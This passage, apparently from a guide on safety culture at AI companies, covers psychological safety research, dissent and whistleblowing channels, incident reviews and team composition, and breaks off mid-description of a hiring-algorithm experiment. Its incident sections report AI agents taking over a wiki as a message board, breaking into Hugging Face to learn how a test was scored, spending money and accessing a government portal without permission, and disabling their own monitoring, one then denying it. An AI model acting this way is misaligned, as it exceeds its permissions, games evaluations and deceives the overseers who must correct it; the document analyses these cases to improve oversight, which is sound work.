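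Someone who fears looking foolish will watch how the manager treats the next person with bad news. Someone who fears dismissal needs an anonymous channel, and a check some months later on how the company has treated those who used it. Someone who fears losing equity needs a change in their contract. An engineer who is unsure whether an odd result is dangerous can benefit from asking a knowledgeable outsider. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI company insiders, runs a service that lets them question independent experts anonymously without revealing confidential information.

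### What the research on psychological safety measured

Amy Edmondson's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999) established psychological safety as a property of teams. She studied 51 teams in a manufacturing company, asking members, for example, whether the team held mistakes against people. Teams that scored higher for psychological safety did more of what she called learning behaviour, such as seeking feedback and discussing errors. Teams that did more of this also performed better. But this was one company, and the study could not rule out that success had made the teams feel safe.

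Frazier and colleagues pooled 136 samples, covering more than 22,000 people and nearly 5,000 groups, in *Psychological Safety: A Meta-Analytic Review and Extension* (2017). Psychological safety correlated at about 0.6 with learning behaviour, 0.5 with information sharing and 0.4 with task performance, none of which is a count of accidents. These correlations are large for workplace research, but a correlation of 0.4 means psychological safety statistically accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in performance. In many of the studies, the same people rated both psychological safety and the outcomes, which tends to inflate the correlations.

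Some evidence suggests that the findings apply to AI teams. Sanner and Bunderson's 2015 meta-analysis found that psychological safety was more strongly linked to learning and performance in knowledge-intensive work. Google studied about 180 of its own teams and concluded that psychological safety mattered more to their effectiveness than any other factor it examined, although it published this as management advice rather than a research paper.

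Members of the same team may not feel equally safe raising objections. Nembhard and Edmondson (2006) surveyed staff in 23 neonatal intensive care units and found that physicians felt safer speaking up than nurses, who felt safer than respiratory therapists. The gap was smaller where the unit's leaders invited and appreciated other people's contributions. In an AI team, a nurse hired to advise on a medical product may hesitate to object while the machine learning engineers think everyone speaks freely.

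The evidence is less clear on how to create psychological safety where it is missing. O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020) reviewed 14 interventions in healthcare, including workshops and simulations, and found mixed results, so it is doubtful whether a one-day course is worth running. The questions managers ask staff day to day, and what they do with the answers, may help more.

### Whether psychological safety lowers standards

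Edmondson argues that psychological safety and high standards are separate, and that a team can have both. Some managers worry that a team where nobody fears punishment will become careless, but a lead can reject a badly designed evaluation and still thank the engineer who admitted its flaws.

Some evidence supports the objection, though. In *The Limits of Psychological Safety*, Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli (2023) found that beyond a certain level, more psychological safety was associated with worse performance on routine tasks. Holding people collectively accountable reduced the problem. In an experiment with student teams, Pearsall and Ellis (2011) found that teams whose members judged actions mainly by their results cheated more when they felt psychologically safe, presumably because members found it easier to suggest cheating. A group of engineers could likewise feel comfortable agreeing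 to skip a test.

These findings support keeping clear standards and disciplining reckless acts, as just culture still does, but they do not justify making people afraid. Much of the work of testing a new model is far from routine, and its value depends on people admitting when they do not understand a result.

### From a remark in a meeting to a public resignation

Objecting in a meeting is the mildest option and often the best, because the people who can fix the problem are in the room. However, it leaves no record, and a manager can soon forget it. A written dissent that someone must answer solves this, but it puts the objector's name on a document that may embarrass a superior.

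Staff who report a problem anonymously have to leave out details that could reveal who they are. If only three people ran an evaluation, a precise description of its flaws will identify the writer, but a vague one may give investigators too little to act on. A reporting line that lets investigators send questions back without learning who the reporter is reduces this problem. Staff can next appeal to the board, whose members can overrule a chief executive but may need a technical adviser to judge who is right.

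Disclosure to a regulator brings in an outsider with legal powers. A public resignation reaches the most people, but it ends the objector's access to the evidence and leaves the company with one fewer critic.

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, by a journalist who has worked extensively with whistleblowers, reports that almost all of them tried an official channel before going to the press or legislators. Internal reporting has its own risks. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites a finding that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) involved people who had first reported internally. That figure makes internal reporting look riskier than it is, partly because most people start there, including 75% of those in the SEC's successful cases in 2021, and partly because an employer can't punish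 an outside report it doesn't know about.

### A dissent that someone has to answer

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has a procedure for "differing professional opinions". Suppose an AI company adopted it. An engineer there tests whether a new model conceals what it is doing, and the model passes. She thinks the result is worthless because the model could detect it was being tested. Her manager wants to report the pass.

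She would first raise her objection informally. If the safety report needed her agreement, she could withhold it and attach her reasons, and her managers would have to respond in writing before issuing the report. The NRC has a separate procedure for this, called non-concurrence. If she still disagreed, she would submit a formal opinion that set out the prevailing view, how her view differed, and what might happen if the company ignored hers.

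A senior manager would then appoint a small panel of people who understood the subject but had not worked on the decision, including one from a list she had proposed. The panel would agree with her in writing on what her concerns were, which would make it harder for the panel to answer an easier question instead. It would read the logs, interview both sides and report to the senior manager, who would send her a decision with reasons. She could appeal to the chief executive, whose nearest equivalent at the NRC is the executive director for operations.

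This deals well with the fear that nobody will listen, but less well with the fear of retaliation, because her managers know who filed the opinion and the official who decides often heads the office whose position she is disputing. An internal NRC study of reprisal and chilling effects, completed in 2018, described staff who were reluctant to use the agency's dissent procedures because they feared for their careers. Some who had used them believed they had received worse appraisals or lost work as a result. Such beliefs are enough to discourage others from objecting, even though they don't prove retaliation.

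*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) is a plan for a hypothetical US government project to build human-level AI. It recommends a dissent channel that must resolve concerns as well as receive them, and a surrogate who represents dissenters so they can stay anonymous. This could work in a large company, but on a team of five, colleagues would probably guess who had objected.

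An AI company would also need a much faster procedure than the NRC's, which takes months. OpenAI restarted its largest training run ten days after announcing its August pause, so a company could give the panel a week.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise their staff

OpenAI (2026) revised its Raising Concerns Policy in January. In December 2025, Anthropic published a narrower policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework for catastrophic risks.

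| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services to the company | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners and outside evaluators |
| What they may report | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern that OpenAI's AI could cause harm | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Who looks into it | The Compliance team with subject experts, who can pass a safety concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report concerns that officer |
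| Protection for the reporter | A ban on retaliation and an anonymous line that allows replies | A ban on retaliation, an anonymous line run with an outside company's software, and a promise to monitor and review compliance |

OpenAI's policy is much broader, but it treats misconduct reports and AI safety concerns differently. For misconduct, OpenAI promises a fact-finding investigation. It aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days, and it may check later whether the reporter has suffered retaliation. For an AI safety concern, Compliance checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, which OpenAI says is not a formal investigation. The NRC's panel would have to address the engineer's worthless test itself. Under OpenAI's policy, she could learn that the right executives had considered her view without anyone independent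 deciding whether she was right.

As of July 2026, Anthropic described its anonymous channel more narrowly, as a way to report violations of its commitments. It also listed an emergency alert system and a general forum for safety suggestions, but someone worried about a danger that the Responsible Scaling Policy overlooks may have to raise it under their own name. Reports also go to the officer responsible for making the policy work, who has an interest in finding that it works.

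According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI offers no appeal or direct route to the board's safety committee for someone who raises a concern and disagrees with the outcome. AIWI also found it unclear how independent the Compliance team is from executives, and whether staff could enforce the promise of no retaliation in court. AIWI campaigns for stronger protection, but anyone can check these gaps against the policy. As of January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies.

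### OpenAI's old exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and put about $2 million at risk, which AIWI says was 85% of his family's net worth. According to an online post that AIWI cites, the agreements bound more than 500 former employees.

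After press coverage, OpenAI dropped the terms, said it would not take back vested shares, and released most former staff from the promise. That June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried the signers were not yet illegal.

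OpenAI opened its anonymous Integrity Line in April 2024 and published its first policy on raising concerns that October. The policy was three pages long, and the 2026 version is 13. Former employees may now criticise the company, but OpenAI still forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets except in disclosures that the law protects. That rule is reasonable for a company with valuable technology, but it often prevents critics from publishing the evidence that would show whether they are right.

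### Legal protection in California and Europe

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a breach of the Act, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief officers and directors each quarter. AIWI found no commitment in OpenAI's policy to the monthly updates or quarterly briefings, though the company may provide them in practice.

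The biggest gap in SB 53 is that its special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces this narrowing to late amendments. A product engineer who happens to discover a dangerous capability may therefore be excluded, as contractors are. The engineer might still have a claim under California's general labour law. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a guide for employers by the law firm Debevoise, lists that law among the grounds on which dismissed staff could sue.

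Legal protection also depends on whom the employee tells. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, quoted by Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, says existing law protects Californian whistleblowers who report internally or to the government, but not those who go to private outsiders or the press. He doubts that the law should protect disclosures to outside safety groups.

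EU law goes further in this respect. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. It can also protect someone who goes to the media, for instance if an earlier report brought no action in time or if the public is in imminent danger. But the report has to concern a breach of EU law. Someone who reports a danger that no law addresses yet is no better protected than when the thirteen signed their letter. Most staff of American companies work in the United States, where the directive is unlikely to help them.

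US federal law has no whistleblower protection specific to AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In August 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) was still urging Congress to strengthen the proposals before it. Securities law helps when the concern is also about misleading investors, and SEC rules bar companies from using confidentiality agreements to keep people from contacting the agency. However, under a Supreme Court ruling, the main federal protection against retaliation in securities law does not cover people who report only inside their company.

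### What happened after people spoke

AIWI has published case studies of six named whistleblowers and sixteen anonymous disclosures from AI and other large technology companies. All six named whistleblowers tried internal channels first, and in every case the company later changed something. Jack Poulson's resignation, for example, contributed to Google's decision to end work on a censored search engine for China. The whistleblowers themselves fared worse. Only one of the six still works for the company where they raised the concern. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 but has not found work since.

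These cases do not show how often speaking up succeeds. AIWI chose the 22 from more than 70 it reviewed, and people whose warnings had no effect are less likely to become known. The effects are also hard to trace. AIWI credits Kokotajlo with influencing SB 53 in one passage but calls the direct link unknown in another.

Sayidali and colleagues recount that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and denied any connection with her concerns. She denies the accusation. In February, Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter about how hard it is to let values govern actions, and Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its move into advertising.

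Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September attracted far more attention. After three years of research there and at OpenAI, he wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) reports that within days three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate were backing the same legislation. The colleagues' public support suggests that they did not expect to lose their jobs for it, though prominent researchers risk less than new hires. David Robinson left OpenAI later that month.

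Soon afterwards, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Constantin writes that before firing them, OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research. The three say they never shared confidential information outside the company. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

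The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI's policy lists leaks and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct, and a company has to be able to enforce such rules. But the firings can deter other staff from objecting even if OpenAI was justified, because colleagues cannot tell from its statements which conversations broke the rules. The researchers warned of this effect in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. A company that works with outside evaluators could reduce the uncertainty by stating in writing what staff may share with each of them and having someone outside the objector's management review any dismissal that follows a safety complaint.

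### Signs of a channel nobody trusts

If a company with thousands of staff receives no reports in a year, the most likely explanation is that people don't know about the reporting channel or are afraid to use it. A high share of anonymous reports is another warning sign. AIWI recommends tracking that share, along with retaliation and reporters' satisfaction. Surveys can also help, but a manager can learn a good deal by asking a few engineers to name one report that changed a decision.

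It is a worse sign when concerns reach journalists before they reach the compliance team. AIWI found its sixteen anonymous disclosures within a single year, and six concerned OpenAI. One described a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI's security staff had built to search internal messages and documents for the likely source of leaks. A company may have good reasons to look for leakers. But employees who know about such a tool may doubt that the anonymous reporting line is anonymous, even though OpenAI says it cannot access data that would identify the people who use it.

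People who raise serious concerns only in their exit interviews, or who consult a lawyer before speaking to their manager, have already decided that the internal channel is unsafe or useless.

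## Learning from incidents and near misses

A report makes a company safer only if someone works out why the event happened and changes whatever allowed it. Near misses are especially useful because they are much more common than disasters and do little harm, but they are also the easiest events to keep quiet about.

### From a report to a working fix

Suppose an engineer is running an AI coding agent when it deletes her colleague's test data, which it had no reason to touch. She restores a backup within an hour. No customer notices, and she could easily leave the incident unreported.

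Whether an engineer has to report an event depends on how the company defines an incident. Definitions borrowed from older fields can miss what AI agents do. In 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German programming wiki and used it as a message board. The EU code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the wiki case fits neither category cleanly. A better definition would cover any action outside an agent's permissions and any loss of monitoring, whether or not harm followed.

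The engineer may have given the agent too much access herself. The company should therefore promise in writing, before anything goes wrong, to apply just culture to anyone who reports an event. It can still discipline people for hiding one.

Whoever is on duty then sorts the reports by how bad each event could have been. Without this step, staff stop reporting small things. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which had a partial meltdown in 1979, habitually handled routine anomalies informally because, as Barkett and colleagues explain, treating each one as a potential crisis was unsustainable. Sorting lets a company record every anomaly and investigate only a few. The deleted test data deserves a full investigation if the same permissions would have let the agent delete the only copy of a model's safety results.

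The investigation should end in a blameless review, a practice that Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) helped spread through the software industry. The reviewers write down what happened, in order, and ask why each step seemed reasonable to the person who took it. They can record that the engineer granted the access, but they must also ask why the broad setting was the default and why no alarm went off. They also need the agent's logs, because the agent's own account may be false. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends deciding in advance which records developers must keep for investigators.

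Each fix needs an owner and a date, and should preferably change the system rather than just remind people to be careful. Kellogg and colleagues (2017) examined 302 investigations at an American academic medical centre. The most common remedy was training, at 20%, and the same kinds of event kept happening despite repeated investigations. In the example, narrowing the agent's default permissions would help more than a memo. Some weeks later, someone other than the owner should try to make the agent delete protected data in a test copy. If the attempt fails, the company can close the action and send a short account to every team that uses the agent.

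### How aviation separates reporting from punishment

In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood the controller's clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

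The FAA started a national reporting programme in 1975, but pilots had good reason not to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 the reports have gone to NASA, which has no power over pilots, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Pilots, controllers and mechanics include a name and telephone number in their reports so that NASA's analysts can call with questions. The analysts then remove the identifying details and send the reporter a receipt. Federal rules bar the FAA from using the reports to punish people, except where they concern accidents or crimes.

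Filing a report also protects the pilot from some penalties. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke the rules if it learns of the violation in some other way, but it will not impose a fine or suspension on a pilot who filed a report within ten days. This applies only if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal a lack of competence. The pilot must also have had no other violation in the previous five years.

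Barkett and colleagues recommend a similar system for AI and describe ASRS as anonymous. "Confidential" is more accurate, because NASA knows the reporter's identity long enough to ask questions. This partly solves a problem with anonymous reports, which can be too vague to investigate.

People have sent ASRS around two million reports, which is good evidence that they trust it. NASA passes on warnings about specific hazards, such as a confusing chart or a badly marked runway, and some of those hazards have been easy to correct. The evidence that ASRS made flying safer overall is much weaker. Fatal airline accidents in the United States have become far rarer since 1976, but airlines also adopted terrain and collision warnings, better engines and new crew training in those decades. No comparable country adopted only a reporting system or only the other improvements, so nobody can isolate the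 effect of ASRS.

An AI company could assign a small group with no say over pay, promotion or discipline to receive reports. Getting warnings to competitors, which might have saved the TWA flight, requires an outside body that several companies trust.

### What debriefs achieve

The strongest evidence for reviewing events comes from studies of debriefs, meetings in which people discuss how a task went and what to do differently. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) pooled 46 samples with 2,136 participants. On average, debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations over a control condition, so an average participant who had a debrief did better than about 75% of those who had none. The effect was similar for teams and individuals, in medical and other settings, and in simulations and real work. Debriefs seemed to work better with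 a facilitator and a clear structure.

Keiser and Arthur updated the analysis in 2021 with 61 studies and found a somewhat larger effect, 0.79 standard deviations. These effects are large for a practice that requires few resources. Many of the underlying studies had control groups, so this evidence is much stronger than most research on safety culture.

However, the studies mostly measured task performance, often in training, rather than accident rates. Feedback is also slower in AI work, where a team may not know for months whether its evaluation of a model missed something. A half-hour debrief after each evaluation is still worth trying, particularly if the team discusses what surprised it as well as what failed.

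### Why more reports can mean fewer incidents

*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson's study of eight units in two hospitals, found higher recorded rates of medication errors in units whose nurses rated their manager and teamwork more highly. She had set out to show that better teams make fewer errors. An observer who did not know the error rates then visited the units and found that staff in those with high rates talked more openly about mistakes. Edmondson concluded that the better-led units were probably catching and admitting more errors, not making more. The study was too small to prove this, but it was an early step towards her later work on psychological safety.

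Suppose an AI company has 200 incidents in one year and staff report 10% of them, so managers see 20 reports. The next year it has only 150 incidents, but staff trust the reporting channel more and report 40%, so managers see 60 reports. Reports have tripled while incidents have fallen by a quarter. A director with a bonus for reducing reports would therefore have a reason to prefer the first year, despite its higher number of incidents.

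Differences in reporting also distort comparisons of incident counts between companies. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Those figures mainly reflect how much each company had published in a form METR could use, so a company that published nothing would have a count of zero.

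A company can estimate its reporting rate by searching a random sample of agent logs for incidents, then checking whether staff had already reported each one.

### How quickly OpenAI reported its incidents

OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 let readers compare one company's practice with this procedure. The time between an event and the first known notice to the people affected, or to the public, varied widely.

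| Event | When it happened | First notice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take over the German wiki | From mid-May | 5 September, to the public | About 16 weeks |
| Model enters an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 10 September, to the agency that runs it | 12 weeks |
| Model spends cryptocurrency without permission | 26 June | Mid-October, to the public | About 16 weeks |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July, to Hugging Face | About a week |
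| Agents weaken their own monitoring | 3 and 6 October | 20 October, to the public | About two weeks |

OpenAI responded most slowly to the Hugging Face incident before the break-in, though the incident's row in the table looks good. According to OpenAI's technical report, in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the message board again, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After an outage on 4 July, the company opened a security incident and repaired the affected system, but the leaders in charge did not realise how significant the agents' communication was. Testing resumed on 7 July, four days before the agents got into Hugging Face.

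OpenAI connected the two companies' investigations on 20 July, told Hugging Face that day and told the public the next. It disclosed the event quickly once it saw that it was serious, but it had taken nearly two months to recognise the warnings.

The wiki case is harder to excuse. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers discovered roughly 17,000 posts on the site and published their findings first. OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's explanation that the event was "similar to the ones we'd shared". But similarity is a reason to disclose when the goal is to learn from incidents, because a repeated event suggests a common cause. According to Fortune (2026), two members of Congress had also asked OpenAI about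 similar cases after the Hugging Face break-in, and one says the company refused to answer.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. But Services Australia could not check that for itself until it knew about the breach. Emails and texts obtained for Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) showed that the government was also responsible for some of the later delay.

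OpenAI's reporting then became more systematic. On 16 September it published six cases, the first under a new disclosure framework, and began introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By mid-October its disclosure page listed 19 cases. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI had taken months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The four newest cases were all from June, and OpenAI had not known about three of them until August or September.

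OpenAI disclosed the October monitoring cases within about two weeks, which suggests that the new process helped. But an October disclosure could include only the early October incidents that OpenAI had found quickly. Any that will take months to find are still missing, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Publishing the date of discovery beside the date of each event would show whether a delay came from slow detection, which calls for better monitoring, or from slow disclosure, which calls for a deadline.

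### How deep OpenAI's explanations go

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the technical causes of the incident in detail. It reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. The agents kept trying when they should have stopped. Training had rewarded some earlier cheating, and the monitoring that OpenAI used elsewhere did not cover these tests.

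The organisational explanation is much less detailed. OpenAI admits that weak escalation contributed, and it does not single out the on-call staff for blame. But it does not explain why the observation in late May did not reach the people who could have acted on it, and in August it was still reviewing the practices involved. House Democrats later alleged that executives had answered earlier warnings about monitoring by saying that the tests had to move fast. If so, a full review would have to treat production pressure as a possible cause.

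Outside investigators did not fill this gap, because OpenAI's investigation process and planned fixes were outside their scope. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI with access to about 1,300 transcripts. Their work was still a useful independent check. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, whereas OpenAI put more weight on the search for answers. They also acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions.

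OpenAI's shorter reports sometimes cover more than the agent's behaviour too. When a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission, OpenAI found that its automated grader had marked some of the resulting answers correct. That points to a problem in how the company scores its models, which could affect many other tasks.

In October, one agent turned off alerts to the security team during a repair, and another removed a monitor and then denied it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both had treated routine coding instructions as permission. OpenAI said it had no "satisfying explanation" yet. It had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). A review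 should therefore examine why agents doing ordinary coding work were able to switch off their own monitoring, as well as why they did it.

### Whether the fixes worked

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI promised clearer rules on what staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve its restart. These rules directly address the failures of May and June, but the published plan gives no owner or deadline for individual fixes and describes many as still in development. OpenAI may track the fixes internally, but outsiders cannot tell which are finished.

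OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because the company had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. A fairer test would use incidents that the people improving the monitors had never seen.

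The October cases were closer to such a test, and the results were mixed. OpenAI found the problems quickly, but the agents had weakened the safeguard the company was relying on to prevent another incident like the one involving Hugging Face. OpenAI says it is making monitoring harder to disable and developing tests of whether models tend to evade it. A follow-up report on those tests would show whether the fixes worked.

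### How a learning system fails

A review that ends with "the engineer made a mistake" usually leads to a reminder or a training course, and the next tired engineer makes the same mistake. An investigation of an AI agent can end in the same way with "the model was misaligned", which may be true but does not explain who gave the model its access or why nobody noticed what it was doing.

Other reviews identify the right causes, but no one makes the fixes. The engineer responsible for a fix moves to a new project, or her manager postpones it each quarter because a launch comes first. A list of overdue fixes, sorted oldest first, makes these delays visible. If managers can close a fix without evidence that it worked, hazards will remain after their fixes have been removed from the list.

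Lawyers can also prevent learning, often understandably, because a frank account of a company's failings may help someone sue it. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than sixty people involved in responding to data breaches. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, restricted who could see the findings, and sometimes asked for no written report. OpenAI's outside experts on the Hugging Face incident, including the security company CrowdStrike, also worked to assist its lawyers, but OpenAI still published a detailed technical report, so legal involvement does not have to keep the findings secret.

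A company can reduce the conflict by agreeing with its lawyers, before anything goes wrong, that engineers will always get a written account of the facts and the fixes. The lawyers can keep their advice on liability in a separate document.

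## Choosing the mix of disciplines on a team

Teams learn from incident reviews about hazards that have already appeared. Someone has to spot new ones before launch, and people tend to spot what their training has prepared them to see. An engineer might notice that a medical chatbot invents a dose, while a nurse might notice that patients will misread a correct one. Managers therefore add designers, lawyers and experts in the product's field to engineering teams. Each addition adds to the payroll and takes up meeting time, but the evidence that mixed teams perform better is weaker than many managers assume.

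Most of that evidence concerns either functional diversity (variety in professional background) or demographic diversity (variety in age, sex or ethnicity). People often quote results about one as if they applied to the other. A team of five men and five women who all trained as machine learning engineers has no functional diversity, and it will not learn how women and men experience its product by hiring a lawyer. Companies also have moral and legal reasons to offer equal opportunities, whatever research finds about performance.

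### Average effects on team performance

Several analyses have pooled studies of team diversity and performance. Horwitz and Horwitz (2007) combined 35 studies, and Bell and colleagues (2011) combined 92. *The Role of Context in Work Team Diversity Research* (Joshi and Roh, 2009) covered 8,757 teams in 39 studies. The largest analysis, *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024), used searches in 13 languages and gathered 2,638 results from 615 reports. The table shows average correlations between diversity and performance. Its figures for the three older analyses were compiled in *Composition considerations for fluid teams* (Driskell, Funke and colleagues, 2024).

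| Analysis | Professional or job-related diversity | Demographic diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Horwitz and Horwitz | 0.13 with quality of work, 0.07 with quantity | About zero |
| Joshi and Roh | 0.04 overall, 0.13 for professional function alone | −0.03 |
| Bell and colleagues | 0.10 for functional background | −0.11 for race, −0.06 for sex, −0.03 for age |
| Wallrich and colleagues | 0.04 | 0.01 |

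These effects are small. A correlation of 0.10 means that a team with more variety than average has roughly a 53% chance of performing better than average, instead of 50%. At 0.04, the chance is roughly 51%. Before they saw their results, Wallrich and colleagues decided to treat any correlation below 0.1 as too small to matter, and all their averages fell below that.

Bell's figure and the newer one differ partly because they cover different things. Wallrich and colleagues' job-related category includes differences in how long people have worked somewhere as well as in their profession, and nearly half of their results came from management teams. They also found stronger correlations in articles that set out to test whether diversity helps than in articles that reported it only in passing, so readers who know only the first kind will probably overestimate the effect.

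Professional variety seems to matter more when the work is new or difficult. In Bell's analysis, the correlation between variety in functional background and performance was 0.16 in design and cross-functional teams and about zero in most others. It reached 0.18 when the outcome was creativity or innovation. Wallrich and colleagues found the same pattern across all types of diversity, with a correlation of 0.058 in research and development teams and 0.020 elsewhere. The difference was clearest for job-related diversity. Looking for unknown hazards in an AI product resembles research more than routine production, so an AI team is probably among those that gain most from professional variety.

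The effects of diversity also vary widely around these averages. For job-related diversity, Wallrich and colleagues estimated that 80% of true effects lie between −0.15 and 0.23, so a mix that helps one team could harm another. The effects of demographic diversity also varied with the setting. Joshi and Roh found that mixing men and women correlated with worse performance in mostly male occupations (−0.09) and better performance in balanced ones (0.11). This suggests that how people treat one another matters more than the mix itself. Wallrich and colleagues wanted to test whether psychological safety improves the results of diverse teams, but too few studies had measured it.

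The outcomes in these analyses include profits, sports results and managers' ratings, but none of the analyses counted hazards. Nearly all the underlying studies are correlational. The analyses give good reason to doubt that mixed teams perform much better in general, but they can't show whether a lawyer would catch a particular kind of fault.

### What cross-functional teams gain and lose

Keller's 2001 study of 93 research and product development groups in four companies suggests how the gains arise. Groups with more functional diversity communicated more with people outside the group, and through that communication they produced work of better technical quality and kept closer to schedule and budget a year later. But the same groups became less cohesive, and their members felt more stress at work, which reduced cohesion further.

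Ancona and Caldwell (1992), in *Demography and Design*, found a similar trade-off among 409 people in 45 new product teams at five high-technology companies. Functional diversity increased communication with people outside the team, and managers rated teams with more of this communication as more innovative. But diversity also directly reduced performance, possibly because dissimilar colleagues found it harder to work together.

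Both studies suggest that a specialist's outside contacts are part of her value to a team. An employment lawyer who still talks to other employment lawyers will hear about a new kind of discrimination claim before it appears in a textbook. If the company fills her week with internal meetings, it may lose this benefit and still have the stress and friction. The stress also matters for safety, because tired people who don't feel close to their colleagues may be less willing to raise an awkward problem.

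### The experiment on AI engineers

Controlled experiments on people who build AI systems are rare. In one, *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked about 400 machine learning engineers to each write an algorithm that predicts people's mathematical ability from the biographical details on a job application. Most of the engineers were taking a university bootcamp, where the task was graded homework, and 60 were freelancers with nearly four years of experience on average. Each algorithm made predictions for 20,000 people whose scores on an international test the researchers already knew. To detect discrimination, the researchers also gave the algorithms pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender.

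The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups. The control group received flawed training data, in which some kinds of people were less likely to appear than others. The second group received data without this flaw. The third received the flawed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth received the same data and reminder, plus a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for the missing people.

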